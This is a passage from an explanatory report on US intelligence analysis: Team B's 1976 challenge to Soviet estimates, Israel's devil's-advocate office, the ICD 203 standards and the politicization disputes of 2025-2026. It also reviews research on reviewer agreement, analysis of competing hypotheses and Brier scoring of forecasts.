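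Two members disagreed about the reason for the Soviet military buildup. In the CIA minutes, Graham says the Soviets were building forces to fight a war and got deterrence as a fringe benefit. Vogt thought the Soviets would rather avoid war and had built up their forces to make the United States reluctant to use nuclear weapons. The summary of Team B's report leaves this disagreement out.

### How the agencies responded

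The outsiders and the agencies worked separately and met formally three times after the first drafts. The Senate committee found that the technical discussions went best, with give-and-take between the two sides. The argument over Soviet objectives was less productive. The agencies sent fairly junior specialists to debate prominent, articulate opponents, and neither side changed its position much on the broad questions.

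The final estimate, issued in December 1976, was somewhat more pessimistic than earlier ones. According to Garthoff, the main text now said that Soviet leaders hoped their nuclear forces would give them more freedom of action abroad, and that they were striving for capabilities that would leave them better off than the United States if war came. It did not say whether they thought this was realistic. The State Department dissented, arguing that Soviet leaders had no such practical objective. The military intelligence services dissented in the other direction, saying that Soviet leaders considered the goal attainable.

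Pipes and Garthoff disagree about how much of this Team B caused. In *Team B*, an article defending the exercise, Pipes (1986) claims that it broke a monopoly on opinion, that the CIA's analysts stopped mirror-imaging, and that views once confined to footnotes prevailed. Garthoff thinks it encouraged the military services and made some of the CIA's language more equivocal, but otherwise changed little. The estimates fit Garthoff's account better. The services had been dissenting in similar terms since 1974, before Team B, and by March 1980 the main text had returned to describing approximate parity and mutual deterrence.

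### The leaks and the Senate's verdict

Details reached the newspapers while the exercise was still going on. On December 26, 1976, *The New York Times* ran an article saying that Team B had turned the estimate 180 degrees, a claim the Senate committee later found false. Nobody established who was responsible for the leaks. On December 2, Pipes's group had discussed how to get its report to a wider audience, for example by having it declassified or by writing articles without secret material. The minutes contain no plan to leak the report, and Wolfowitz worried that opponents would use selective leaks to discredit the team.

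The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence judged that outside review of the estimates was legitimate and that Team B had made some valid criticisms, especially on technical points. But Pipes's team represented only one segment of opinion, so its conclusions were predetermined. It also spent much of its effort criticizing old estimates, though its task was to write alternatives to parts of the new one. The committee wanted outside critiques to continue, with more representative panels and closer supervision. It also criticized the official estimate for discussing Soviet objectives too briefly to be useful.

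Three senators added their own views. Gary Hart, a Democrat, called the exercise "little more than a camouflage" for a political effort to make the estimate bleaker. He pointed out that the regular process already let agencies dissent, and that the Defense Department had more people on Team A than either the CIA or the State Department.

Daniel Patrick Moynihan, also a Democrat, defended the selection. He argued that the purpose was to find out why earlier estimates had been misleading, so it made sense to choose people who disagreed with them. He wrote that a similar exercise in 1962 might have used analysts who had doubted the "missile gap", the supposed Soviet lead in missiles that turned out not to exist. Malcolm Wallop, a Republican, objected that the committee had refused to say which team was right. He thought nobody could judge the quality of an estimate without asking whether it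 was accurate.

Pipes also had a reasonable complaint about the inquiry. Its main investigator was a recently retired CIA officer who later rejoined the agency, and Pipes says the first draft of its report accused the team of bad faith. The committee revised the draft after Pipes, Nitze and Graham submitted rebuttals, and the published version omits the personal attacks.

### What became known after the Cold War

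Wallop's test is much easier to apply now. The table sets some of Team B's claims against the later facts, as Garthoff gives them.

| Subject | Team B in 1976 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Backfire bomber | Perhaps 500 built by early 1984 | 235 |
| Mobile missiles | The SS-16 program would continue apace, and the Soviets could secretly convert shorter-range SS-20s to reach America | They deployed no SS-16s and converted no SS-20s |
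| Military spending | The civilian economy was unlikely to restrain it | Leaders had just cut back its rate and did not raise it for nine years |
| Detecting submarines without sound | The Soviets might already have deployed some systems | The threat never arose |

Team B's claim about submarine detection shows most clearly how it treated missing evidence. American missile submarines were safe as long as the Soviet Union could not find them in the open ocean. The team knew that the Soviets had spent heavily on detection methods that did not use sound, such as sensing magnetic disturbances, and found the absence of a deployed system "difficult to understand". It suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed some systems without the US intelligence agencies knowing, although a simpler explanation was that the research had not worked.

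The inference is wrong because concealment can make the absence of evidence less informative, but cannot turn it into evidence that the system exists. Suppose analysts initially put the chance that such a system exists at 50 percent, and would have a 60 percent chance of spotting it if it did. If they look and find nothing, the probability that it exists falls to about 29 percent. If the Soviets could hide it perfectly, the probability would stay at 50 percent. Analysts made much the same mistake about Iraq a generation later.

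The team had a stronger case against the official forecast, which gave the Soviets little chance of success in the next ten years. The team pointed out that nobody understood the research well enough to be that sure.

Missile accuracy is a more surprising case, because the committee had praised the technical teams. Analysts measure accuracy by the radius within which half the warheads land. Before 1976 the agencies estimated this radius at about 470 meters for the first Soviet missiles with independently aimed warheads. Team B challenged the figure, and later estimates generally used about 400 meters. Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, found the Soviet figures in the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a former defense industry adviser in the Communist Party's Central Committee. The real radius was 650 to 700 meters, so the original estimate had already overstated the missiles'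 accuracy and the revision increased the error.

Suppose a warhead destroys a missile silo if it lands within 400 meters, and its misses follow a bell curve. Its chance of success is about 39 percent with the old accuracy estimate, 50 percent with the new one and 20 percent with the true figure for the least accurate of these missiles.

Team B may not have caused the revision. Garthoff says that where later estimates seemed to adopt its criticisms, the reason was new evidence. Podvig adds that the change mattered little by itself, and that the agencies made a more serious error about the next generation of missiles. They credited these with a radius of 220 to 280 meters, while Soviet planners put it at 350 to 400. The Soviet Union did not reach the ability to destroy American silos until 1991, and then only barely, though US intelligence had reported that ability a decade earlier. The committee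 had praised the quality of the technical discussion and deliberately left open who was right, but the discussion had not made the estimate more accurate.

Soviet intentions are harder to establish, but the records are evidence against Pipes's team on this question too. Podvig found that the Soviet Union had put much of its effort into surviving an attack and striking back, with hardened electronics, mobile missiles and early-warning systems. It considered guided warheads that would have made its missiles far more accurate, but did not deploy them in the late 1970s or early 1980s. He found nothing in the documents to suggest that a first strike was an objective.

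Team B still has defenders. In 2025 the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, credited Team B with changing how the CIA assessed the Soviet threat, and argued that mirror-imaging still distorts American analysis. The institute's excerpts from the team's report omit the sentence about choosing members for their somber views.

The warning about mirror-imaging holds up in one respect. Pipes's team objected to the unproven assumption that Soviet weapons programs were mainly a reaction to American ones. Podvig's evidence supports that objection, since he traces the buildup primarily to the inertia of the Soviet defense industry. But his explanation does not support the team's own theory, also unproven, that the Soviets had a plan for world domination.

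### Designing an outside review

Despite Team B's poor reputation, the WMD Commission called for more competitive analysis after the Iraq intelligence failure. Whether competing teams help depends heavily on how the sponsor sets them up.

Moynihan's defense of a one-sided team works only if the sponsor already knows which way the estimates are wrong. The Board thought the official estimates were not alarming enough, but on missile accuracy they were too alarming, and nobody appointed a team to argue that. A one-sided case is useful when someone else is arguing the other side. The committee's alternative, a representative panel, might have been fairer, but it could also have produced the kind of compromise text that officials had complained about since the 1960s. Two teams with opposite assignments would have avoided both problems. Anyone who hires outsiders to test an AI model also has to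 decide whose suspicions they will investigate.

The question put to the outsiders matters as much as who is on the team. If they are asked "How many Backfires will the Soviet Union have by 1984?", both sides can check the answer in 1984. But if they are asked whether the Soviet Union seeks global hegemony, almost any evidence can be made to fit a yes, because caution can be read as patience and restraint as deception. Even a precise question may take a long time to resolve, as missile accuracy did, so a sponsor should ask for some predictions that can be checked within a few years.

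Team B's members made a good proposal of this kind themselves. They recommended to the Board that each major estimate include an annex reviewing the previous two to ten years of forecasts, written by people who had not made those forecasts. Such a review would have caught the error in their own Backfire forecast within a decade.

The exercise recorded disagreement between the institutions well. The final estimate set out the positions of the State Department and the military services, and Pipes's team wrote a separate report that the agencies could not edit. As a result, readers can still compare their views half a century later. If the two sides had negotiated a joint text, much of this evidence would have been lost.

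### Israel's devil's advocates

After the surprise attack of October 1973, Israel's military intelligence directorate tried to make dissent permanent by creating a small office to argue against the directorate's own assessments. The office is often called *Ipcha Mistabra*, Aramaic for roughly "the opposite is more likely". Yosef Kuperwasser, a former head of the directorate's research division, wrote in a 2007 paper for the Brookings Institution that highly regarded officers staffed the office, and that their papers went straight to the director of military intelligence and the main decision-makers.

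This design records disagreement and delivers it to top leaders. It does less to solve the problem of who picks the reviewers, since they work for the organization they criticize. Another problem, which Betts pointed out in 1978, is that leaders can easily discount a devil's advocate because they know his job is to disagree. Pipes's team was one-sided, but its members believed what they wrote.

Before Hamas attacked on October 7, 2023, Israel's leaders largely assumed that the group was deterred and did not want a war. According to Israeli press reports, the head of the devil's-advocate office challenged this view in writing in the weeks before the attack. Without the full papers, outsiders cannot tell whether he foresaw a mass invasion or only a greater risk of fighting.

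Another part of military intelligence gave a more specific warning. *The New York Times* reported in November 2023 that Israel had obtained Hamas's plan for such an attack more than a year in advance. In July 2023 an analyst in the signals intelligence unit warned that Hamas had held an exercise closely matching the plan. A colonel in the division responsible for Gaza praised the analysis but dismissed the scenario as imaginary.

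Israel could have tested the colonel's objection by listing the particular preparations the plan described and directing its collectors to look for each one. In Kuperwasser's account, the devil's-advocate office has the right to have its work read, but he mentions no power to order such a test or to make a commander answer its objections.

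## What do the US analytic standards require, and who enforces them?

After the attacks of September 11, 2001 and the intelligence failure over Iraq, the United States wrote rules for every analyst and every finished paper, whereas Israel gave the job of dissent to one small office. The main US directive is Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203). The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the agencies, issues the directive and oversees how they apply it.

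### How the rules came about

In December 2004 Congress passed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act, which created the post of Director of National Intelligence. According to ODNI's archived web page *Objectivity*, the Act requires the director to make someone responsible for ensuring that finished intelligence is timely, objective, independent of political considerations, based on all available sources and consistent with proper tradecraft. The director must also appoint an official, now called the analytic ombuds, to hear analysts' complaints about bias, politicization or poor tradecraft.

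Three months later, the WMD Commission wrote in *Analysis* that the most damaging weakness it had seen was that analysts failed to admit when they had too little information for a defensible judgment. It recommended citations in finished papers so that readers could check individual statements. It also recommended an electronic flag on any paper that relied on a report the agencies had since withdrawn, and common training so that "a high degree of certainty" would mean the same thing at two agencies.

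The Commission called for routine reviews of finished papers and for the lessons of post-mortems to be used in training. The CIA already had a Product Evaluation Staff, but the staff lacked money and prestige, and the Commission thought agencies generally should not be "grading their own papers". It also wanted more competitive analysis, but opposed leaving dissent to a single office because it thought such an office would lose credibility and develop its own biases. It suggested that the director assign devil's advocates case by case.

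ODNI issued the first ICD 203 in June 2007. James Clapper, then the director, signed the current version in January 2015, and ODNI has made two technical amendments since. One, made after August 2022, turned the ombuds into a separate post. The other, apparently made in June 2023, requires annual training. Neither changed the standards.

### What an analyst has to do

ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), the text of the directive, sets five standards that closely follow the Act. Analysis must be objective, independent of political considerations, timely and based on all available sources, and it must meet nine tradecraft standards.

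| Tradecraft standard | What a paper should do |
|---|---|
| Sources | Describe the quality and credibility of sources, data and methods, including possible deception |
| Uncertainty | Give the likelihood of an event and the analyst's confidence, and explain the causes of doubt |
| Assumptions | Separate reported information from assumptions and judgments, and explain what follows if an assumption is wrong |
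| Alternatives | Assess other plausible explanations, and name signs that would make them more or less likely |
| Relevance | Address the customer's concerns and the implications |
| Argument | Put the main message first, reason clearly and acknowledge contrary information |
| Change | State whether a judgment differs from earlier ones, and why |
| Accuracy | Make the most accurate judgment the information allows, without avoiding hard questions |
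| Visuals | Use charts, images or tables where they help |

Analysts who express a probability in words must choose from two sets of phrases, each tied to the same ranges.

| Phrase | Equivalent phrase | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
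| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

Confidence is separate from the likelihood of the event and describes how good the analyst's evidence and reasoning are. Someone who has examined a coin can say with high confidence that heads has an even chance. Someone who knows nothing about a foreign election might also give a candidate an even chance, but with low confidence. The directive forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two.

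The phrases remove some ambiguity, but "likely" still covers everything from 55 to 80 percent, and the directive has no rule for combining several uncertain steps. If each step in a chain of three inferences, like the truck argument in the Iraq estimate, is only just "likely", the conclusion has a probability of about 17 percent, which is "very unlikely". An analyst could therefore use the correct word at every step and still be far too confident in the conclusion.

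### A judgment from 2002, rewritten

In the Iraq estimate, the agencies judged that Iraq had restarted chemical weapons production and probably held 100 to 500 metric tons of agent. The rewrite below is invented and follows ICD 203. It uses only information that some part of the government had in October 2002, and its probabilities are illustrative.

> Iraq likely has some chemical agent, and there is a roughly even chance that it has resumed large-scale production. We have low confidence in these judgments because we have little specific information about the stockpile or current production. At the start of this year we thought Iraq had not resumed large-scale production. We are now less sure, mainly because satellite photographs taken since March show tanker trucks at ammunition depots. Trucks of this type accompanied chemical weapons in the 1980s, and we assume they are doing so now. If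 that assumption is wrong, we lose most of our case for new production. The trucks may instead be doing routine maintenance or supply work. We have also photographed suspected weapons sites much more often this year, which may explain why we have seen more trucks. We would think new production less likely if depots we photographed equally often this year and last showed no increase in traffic, or if inspectors examined the trucks and found no trace of agent.

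A member of Congress who read the original judgment was told that Iraq was making chemical weapons again and roughly how much agent it had. From the rewritten version, the same reader would have learned that the agencies had changed their minds that year, mainly because of trucks, and that nobody had ruled out an ordinary explanation. The reader could then have asked someone to compare the photographs. The rewritten version omits the figure of 100 to 500 tons because pictures of trucks could not support it.

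The rewrite depends on analysts knowing how many extra photographs there were, and many did not know. The directive might have prompted them to ask, since it lists the "technical elements of collection" among the things to consider when describing a source. But a convinced analyst could still have written "very likely", mentioned the innocent explanation in one sentence and dismissed it in the next. The 2002 estimate already contained confidence levels and dissents. A reviewer therefore has to judge the quality of the reasoning as well as check that the required parts are there.

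### Who checks the work

Each agency does most of the checking on its own papers. It must review a selection of its finished products against the standards and report on its program to ODNI every year. It must also train its analysts in the standards annually and name someone to handle their concerns.

At ODNI, the deputy director for mission integration runs a second review across all the agencies. Each year the deputy director chooses subjects or regions to focus on, and reviewers rate papers using the same criteria. The deputy director sends the findings to Congress and the agencies, and turns good papers and common mistakes into training material. This review partly answers the Commission's objection to agencies grading themselves, although the reviewers still work for the head of the intelligence community.

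Product reviewers look for weak work after publication, but the analytic ombuds can hear about a problem while a paper is still in draft. An analyst outside ODNI must exhaust her own agency's procedures before going to the ODNI ombuds, unless she believes those procedures will not keep her name confidential. The ombuds can advise her, arbitrate, recommend a solution or open an inquiry. The promise of confidentiality does not cover serious misconduct or violations of law or ethics.

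The directive does not give the ombuds power to rewrite or withdraw a paper, or discipline a manager. It also sets no penalty for an agency whose papers do badly in the reviews. Enforcement depends on whether senior officials act on what the reviewers and the ombuds tell them.

In 2020, analysts from several agencies complained about the handling of intelligence on Russian and Chinese interference in the US election. They had gone to their managers first, almost all without success. The ombuds of three agencies then took the matter to ODNI's ombuds, who interviewed analysts and leaders and compared officials' public statements with the written assessments. He concluded that ODNI officials had misrepresented the analysis and that there had been attempts to politicize it.

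The ombuds told the director, John Ratcliffe, that Ratcliffe and other leaders had violated the law and the directives. By his own account, the ombuds had a signed resignation letter in his pocket in case Ratcliffe tried to fire him. Ratcliffe let the report go to the Senate unchanged, and his successor accepted its findings and added training on politicization. A complaint can therefore reach the director, but this one required unusual courage from several people and the cooperation of the man they were accusing, and the report came out two months after the election.

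ODNI has since made the ombuds's job more independent on paper. Under ODNI's *Analytic Standards* as Clapper signed it, before the amendments, the ombuds was also chief of the office's Analytic Integrity and Standards Group. The ombuds now holds no other position at ODNI but still reports to the deputy director for mission integration. In June 2026 that official also effectively led the National Intelligence Council, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *New acting intel czar Bill Pulte starts trimming staff as Trump urged* (2026). An analyst who took a complaint about one of the Council's estimates to the ombuds at that time would have been complaining to someone whose boss effectively ran the Council.

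### What outsiders can see

The public can read the directive and a general description of the reviews. ODNI says it evaluates hundreds of finished products from all the agencies, surveys analysts about objectivity and interviews senior customers. The description includes no scores, comparison of agencies or count of complaints. Congress receives an annual report on the results, but outsiders cannot tell from the published material whether papers are improving or whether the agencies with the worst scores acted on them.

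Some results come out through leaks. In July 2026 the journalist Shane Harris reported in *The Atlantic* on an annual survey by the CIA's ombuds. People who described the survey to him said the number of employees worried that political influence was undermining objectivity had risen significantly since President Trump returned to office. Outside the Beltway's *Politicizing Intelligence* (2026) quotes his report at length. The survey was voluntary, and Harris did not know how many people had answered. If worried employees became more willing to respond, the number could rise without any change in opinion across the agency. Publishing the response rate would help readers judge this and seems unlikely to endanger a source.

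### The dispute over Tren de Aragua

The rule that analysis must be independent of politics was tested in 2025. The Trump administration wanted to deport alleged members of Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang, under the Alien Enemies Act, an 18th-century wartime law. Its legal argument linked the gang to Venezuela's government. The White House asked the National Intelligence Council to assess that link, and the council concluded in February that Venezuela's government was probably not directing the gang's activities in the United States.

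Just Security's *When Intelligence Stops Bounding Uncertainty*, a commentary highly critical of the administration, describes what happened next. After the assessment leaked to the press in late March, Tulsi Gabbard, then the Director of National Intelligence, called the leak a "politicization of intelligence". Internal emails later showed that her chief of staff had instructed the Council's leaders to revise the text so it could not be "used against the DNI or POTUS", meaning Gabbard and the president. In early April, the Council finished a new version that softened the language but kept the judgment. ODNI released this version in early May in response to a public records request.

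About a week later, Gabbard fired the Council's acting chair, Mike Collins, and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof, who each had more than 25 years of experience. Her office told AP that the two had opposed Trump, but gave no examples. It also said Gabbard was working to end the "weaponization and politicization" of intelligence, and her deputy chief of staff called them "Biden holdovers". Gabbard also moved the Council from its offices at the CIA to ODNI's, according to The Hill's *Gabbard fires top National Intelligence Council officials*. Just Security reports that she assigned a new internal group to review sensitive assessments before the agencies coordinated them.

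ODNI may have had unpublished evidence against the two officials, but it did not publicly identify a tradecraft error in the assessment. The instruction from Gabbard's chief of staff is also hard to reconcile with the directive, because the second standard bars analysts from shaping an assessment to serve a particular audience or agenda, and protecting the director and the president from embarrassment is such an agenda.

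The analysts kept their conclusion, which suggests that the professional norm was still working in April. The dismissals showed the weakness of the written rule, ICD 203, which promises confidentiality to an analyst who complains but does not protect the job of a manager who signs an unwelcome estimate. Other managers could see that the Council's leaders had been dismissed.

### Using the standards to withdraw analysis

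Leaders can also cite the standards when they reject a paper. Gabbard ordered the Council to rescind two assessments of "anomalous health incidents", the unexplained symptoms that American spies and diplomats have reported since 2016. The assessments had essentially found it "very unlikely" that a foreign adversary was responsible. According to Ingber's *Tulsi Gabbard rescinds the intelligence community's AHI assessments*, Gabbard's memo listed faults including mischaracterized sources and omitted information. These are faults under ICD 203 if the description is accurate, but checking that would require access to the sources.

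The CIA retracted or revised 19 papers in February 2026 after a more elaborate process. The President's Intelligence Advisory Board, the successor to the panel that had asked for Team B, reviewed hundreds of CIA papers from the previous decade and identified the 19. An internal review under the CIA's deputy director reached the same conclusion, and Ratcliffe, who by then headed the agency, ordered the changes. The CIA released redacted versions of three of the papers, on women in white extremist movements, pressure on LGBT activists in the Middle East and North Africa, and contraceptive shortages during the pandemic.

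Several former intelligence officials who read the three papers questioned the reasons for withdrawing them, according to The Contrarian's *When Intelligence Judgments Become the Problem*. The agency announced that all 19 had failed to meet tradecraft standards and to be independent of political consideration. It did not explain what was wrong with each paper or how the Board had chosen the papers it read. If the Board looked mainly at subjects the president disliked, it would have found faults mainly there, even if papers on missiles or trade had just as many. A fairer test would have mixed the suspect papers with a random sample and had reviewers score each one against the nine standards. The CIA could have published the scores without revealing secrets.

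A reviewer needs to be independent of both the analysts and the people who use their analysis. The Board consists of outsiders, which appears to meet the Commission's objection to agencies grading their own work. But its members serve the president, who may have views about which conclusions are biased.

### The offices through 2026

ODNI had just over 2,000 employees when Trump's second term began. By the time Gabbard left in June 2026, it had 1,300, according to congressional aides cited by The Philadelphia Inquirer. Her temporary replacement, Bill Pulte, a housing regulator with no intelligence experience, made further cuts. By late June, about 20 of the Council's staff had left or lost their posts, including senior officers responsible for analyzing Russia, China and Europe.

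ODNI also placed Will Ruger, the deputy director for mission integration, on administrative leave. Under ICD 203, the person in that post directs the reviews of finished intelligence across the agencies and supervises the ombuds, which are the directive's two main safeguards.

Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, defended the cuts. He denied that mass firings were taking place and said that 45 to 50 career officers were simply returning to their home agencies. He had proposed capping ODNI's full-time staff at 650. Some former officials who disliked Pulte's methods agreed that the office was too big. A smaller ODNI could still enforce the standards if it kept its reviewers, but the Council depended heavily on officers on loan from other agencies, whom Pulte was sending back. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Pulte announces 30% ODNI staff reduction hours before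 Clayton vote* that Pulte announced a 30 percent staff reduction and a fifth round of dismissals on July 28, hours before the Senate voted on a permanent director.

The new director, Jay Clayton, took office in August and has reversed some of this. Palmer's *Secret Chaos Inside Trump's Spy Agency Exposed* (2026), which draws on reporting by *The New York Times*, reports that he wants to return ODNI to its "traditional" functions, such as coordinating the agencies. He has fired and reassigned officials himself. In November he was asking some dismissed employees to come back, according to Political Wire's *New Intelligence Chief Trying to Reverse Staff Cuts* (2026). Rehiring can restore the staff fairly quickly, but analysts' willingness to sign unwelcome judgments may take longer to recover. Jim Himes, a Democratic congressman, told Reuters there was "absolutely evidence" that analysts were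 hesitating to write on controversial topics, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US spy agencies to be investigated over Donald Trump handling, Democrats say*.

Congress is the main outside check, since it receives the results of the product reviews and can demand more. But *US intelligence sharing has fractured under Trump, officials say* (Banco and Landay, November 2026) reports that intelligence on Iran and other threats has reached Congress more slowly during Trump's second term, and at times not at all, according to eight current and former officials and people briefed on the matter. House Democrats are preparing investigations.

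Just Security proposes that Congress require the agencies to disclose when political appointees make significant changes to a major assessment, and that it create a permanent review board outside ODNI to hear analysts' complaints. The disclosure rule looks easier to get right. A record of the wording before and after an appointee's edits would let a later investigator see what changed, whichever party was in power. The board would be useful only if the president could not choose all its members and it had access to the same classified evidence as the analysts whose work it judged.

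## Did the reforms make intelligence analysis more accurate?

Nobody has published a direct test of whether US intelligence analysis became more accurate after the reforms. Such a test would need forecasts from before and after, scored by the same rules, and the agencies have released no such record. Researchers have instead tested separate parts of the case for ICD 203. Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman (2018), in *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, split that case into three assumptions:

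- Different reviewers can apply the standards consistently.
- Papers that meet the standards are well reasoned.
- Good reasoning produces accurate judgments.

If any of these is false, the agencies could raise their scores without improving their intelligence. The three researchers ran experiments on consistency and reasoning, and left accuracy for later work.

### Do reviewers agree with each other?

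ODNI's reviewers use a 26-page guide to grade papers on each standard, usually as poor, fair, good or excellent. Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman gave 41 postgraduate students in London a simplified version and about half an hour to study it. The students then graded 27 reports on invented intelligence problems, with three students grading each report. Their agreement was 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the scores differ only because the reports do, and anything under 0.40 counts as poor.

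Another 36 students first practiced for 45 minutes, grading a sample report in small groups until they reached a consensus. Agreement among three students then rose to 0.61, which counts as good. The evidence for training is still weak. Only ten reports had three raters, so the margin of error runs from below zero to 0.89. Students who had practiced together also graded the same report, so their agreement may partly reflect habits they picked up from one another. Even after training, students disagreed substantially about how well a report described its sources and whether its logic was sound, both central problems in the Iraq estimate.

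*Better Together* (Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues, 2019), a larger study, gave more precise results. Its 15 hired raters had experience marking essays, received two hours of training and each graded the same 64 reports. Agreement was 0.37 for a single rater, 0.61 for the average of three raters and 0.90 for the average of all 15.

Averaging raises agreement because one rater's harshness cancels another's leniency. If the agreement between single raters is *r*, the agreement between averages of *k* raters should be about *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). With *r* at 0.37, the formula gives 0.64 for three raters and 0.90 for 15, close to what the researchers measured.

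Under ODNI's guide, two reviewers agree on a grade and a third checks it. This probably makes the scores reasonably consistent, although no outsider has tested the procedure on real papers with experienced reviewers. An agency that has only one person grade each paper should not put much weight on those grades.

### Do high scores mean good reasoning?

In the 2018 experiments, the correlation between the students' scores and ratings by more experienced evaluators was 0.29 without the practice session and 0.61 with it. That is encouraging, but the evaluators belonged to the project that had produced the reports, and there was no other standard to check the scores against.

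The raters in the 2019 study were less impressed with the guide. One said "it rewarded just putting headings and separating information". Another noticed that a report could get a "fair" rating for stating a probability with no explanation, but lose marks for explaining it wrongly. An analyst who noticed this would have a reason to omit the explanation.

Tim van Gelder, who worked on the same project, found other problems. The standards overlap, since considering alternatives is often part of making a logical argument. If a manager adds up the grades, a paper with terrible logic can still score well because of its charts and source descriptions. The standard on accuracy has no numerical score. Reviewers label a judgment "unclear", "conditioned" or "unconditioned" to describe how plainly the analyst committed to it. They usually cannot know yet whether the judgment is true.

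One remedy is a rule that no paper can be rated excellent overall unless its logic is rated excellent. In the 2018 study, replacing simple addition with a scoring system of this kind lowered agreement from 0.29 to about zero among the untrained students and from 0.61 to 0.49 among the trained students. Such rules make sense, but they let one disputed grade change a paper's overall rating.

### Analysis of competing hypotheses

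ICD 203 also tells analysts to use methods that reveal and reduce bias. *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* (Mandel and Tetlock, 2018) says that in practice this means "structured analytic techniques", step-by-step procedures for working through a problem. One of the best known is analysis of competing hypotheses, which the CIA veteran Richards Heuer developed to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence for what one already believes.

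The analyst draws a table with the possible explanations across the top and the evidence down the side. She rates how well each piece of evidence fits each explanation, drops evidence that fits all of them equally well, and picks the explanation with the least evidence against it. A CIA analyst using this method to study Iraq's aluminum tubes would have had to give "rocket casings" its own column and compare every fact with it.

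*Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) illustrates a mathematical flaw in the technique. Ratings run from −2 to +2, but only the negative ones count toward an explanation's score. If four pieces of evidence strongly support explanation A and one strongly contradicts it, A scores −2. Explanation B, with one piece of evidence weakly for it, one weakly against it and three irrelevant, scores −1. The technique therefore ranks B above A, even though A has far more support.

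The same researchers tested the technique on 50 British intelligence analysts, who had 14 months' experience on average. Half, chosen at random, took a half-day course in the technique and then used it. The others worked however they liked. Everyone had to judge which of four tribes a captured man belonged to. The analysts knew what share of the local population each tribe made up (5, 20, 30 and 45 percent) and how common 12 characteristics were in each. The researchers calculated the correct probabilities from these numbers, which gave 46 percent for the most likely tribe and 31, 15 and 8 percent for the others.

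| | With the technique | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Picked the likeliest tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Took the tribes' sizes into account | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Average error in each probability | 26 points | 21 points |
| Average total of the four probabilities | 177% | 154% |

The first two rows come from *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019), and the others from Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami. The difference in average error could be due to chance. But both groups did badly. An analyst who ignored all the evidence and gave each tribe 25 percent would have been off by only 13.5 points on average.

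Analysts who used the technique were much better at recognizing which characteristics helped tell the tribes apart, but this did not lead them to better answers.

Simple arithmetic on the analysts' answers helped more. When the researchers adjusted each analyst's four probabilities to total 100 percent, the average error fell by about a third. Averaging the adjusted answers of all 50 analysts brought the total reduction to 61 percent. Much of the gain from averaging came from extreme answers canceling out, which would happen even with random numbers. But the average also ranked the tribes more accurately, an improvement that averaging random numbers would not produce.

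The test was unfair in some ways. The analysts were new to the technique, and the puzzle gave them exact numbers and a prisoner who had taken a truth serum. The experiment therefore can't show how the technique performs when sources may be lying. Heuer became interested in such methods through that kind of problem, a dispute over whether a Soviet defector was a plant.

Heuer doubted that experiments could settle the question. In 2010 he wrote that he would probably disregard any test that didn't use his technique the way the agencies did, and would trust his own common sense instead. Wanting a realistic test is reasonable, but only the agencies could run one. *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a 2016 RAND Corporation review by Artner, Girven and Bruce, found that the agencies were using the techniques far more than before but had made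 little effort to find out whether they worked.

Earlier experiments had mixed results. In a study that a US military intelligence college published in 2000, structured hypothesis testing markedly improved analysts' accuracy in one experiment and had little effect in another. In other research, devil's advocates sometimes made people more confident in their original view, which is a worry for devil's advocate offices like Israel's.

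RAND's reviewers also read a small sample of finished intelligence. Papers that used structured techniques covered a broader range of outcomes than the others. The techniques may not be the reason, since the analysts who chose them may have been more careful or had more time. In a survey of 80 analysts at one US agency, about one in three said they never used the techniques.

### How to score a forecast

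Someone has to score analysts' judgments to find out whether the reforms made analysis more accurate. Sherman Kent, often called the father of American intelligence analysis, thought such scoring was almost impossible. If an analyst says that a coup is 70 percent likely and it doesn't happen, she may have been wrong or unlucky.

It takes a large number of forecasts to determine whether intelligence analysis became more accurate. An analyst is well calibrated if events she gives a 70 percent chance happen about 70 percent of the time, and likewise for her other probabilities.

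The Brier score measures the accuracy of each forecast. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better.

| Forecast | Event happens | Event does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 | (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 |
| 90% | (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 | (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 |

Lower scores are better under this rule, and analysts score worse on average if they overstate their certainty or are too cautious. If an event has a 60 percent chance of happening, an analyst who says 60 percent can expect an average score of 0.24, while one who says 90 percent can expect 0.33. If the real chance is 90 percent, an analyst who says 90 percent can expect 0.09, while one who says 60 percent can expect 0.18.

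A forecaster needs more than calibration to be useful. In a town where it rains on 30 percent of days, someone who forecasts a 30 percent chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone choose a day for a picnic. A good forecaster also discriminates, giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. A forecaster's Brier score depends on both skills.

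### What happened when Canada kept score

A Canadian government unit showed that an intelligence agency can measure the accuracy of its real forecasts. From 2005 to 2011, analysts covering the Middle East and Africa attached probabilities to their forecasts in internal drafts, such as a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months. The finished reports left these numbers out. Experts from outside the division later recorded what had happened, and *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) scored 1,514 forecasts by 15 analysts.

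The analysts did very well. Their forecasts were on the right side of 50 percent in 94 percent of cases, and their average Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.074. Someone who always forecast the overall rate at which the events happened would have scored 0.240.

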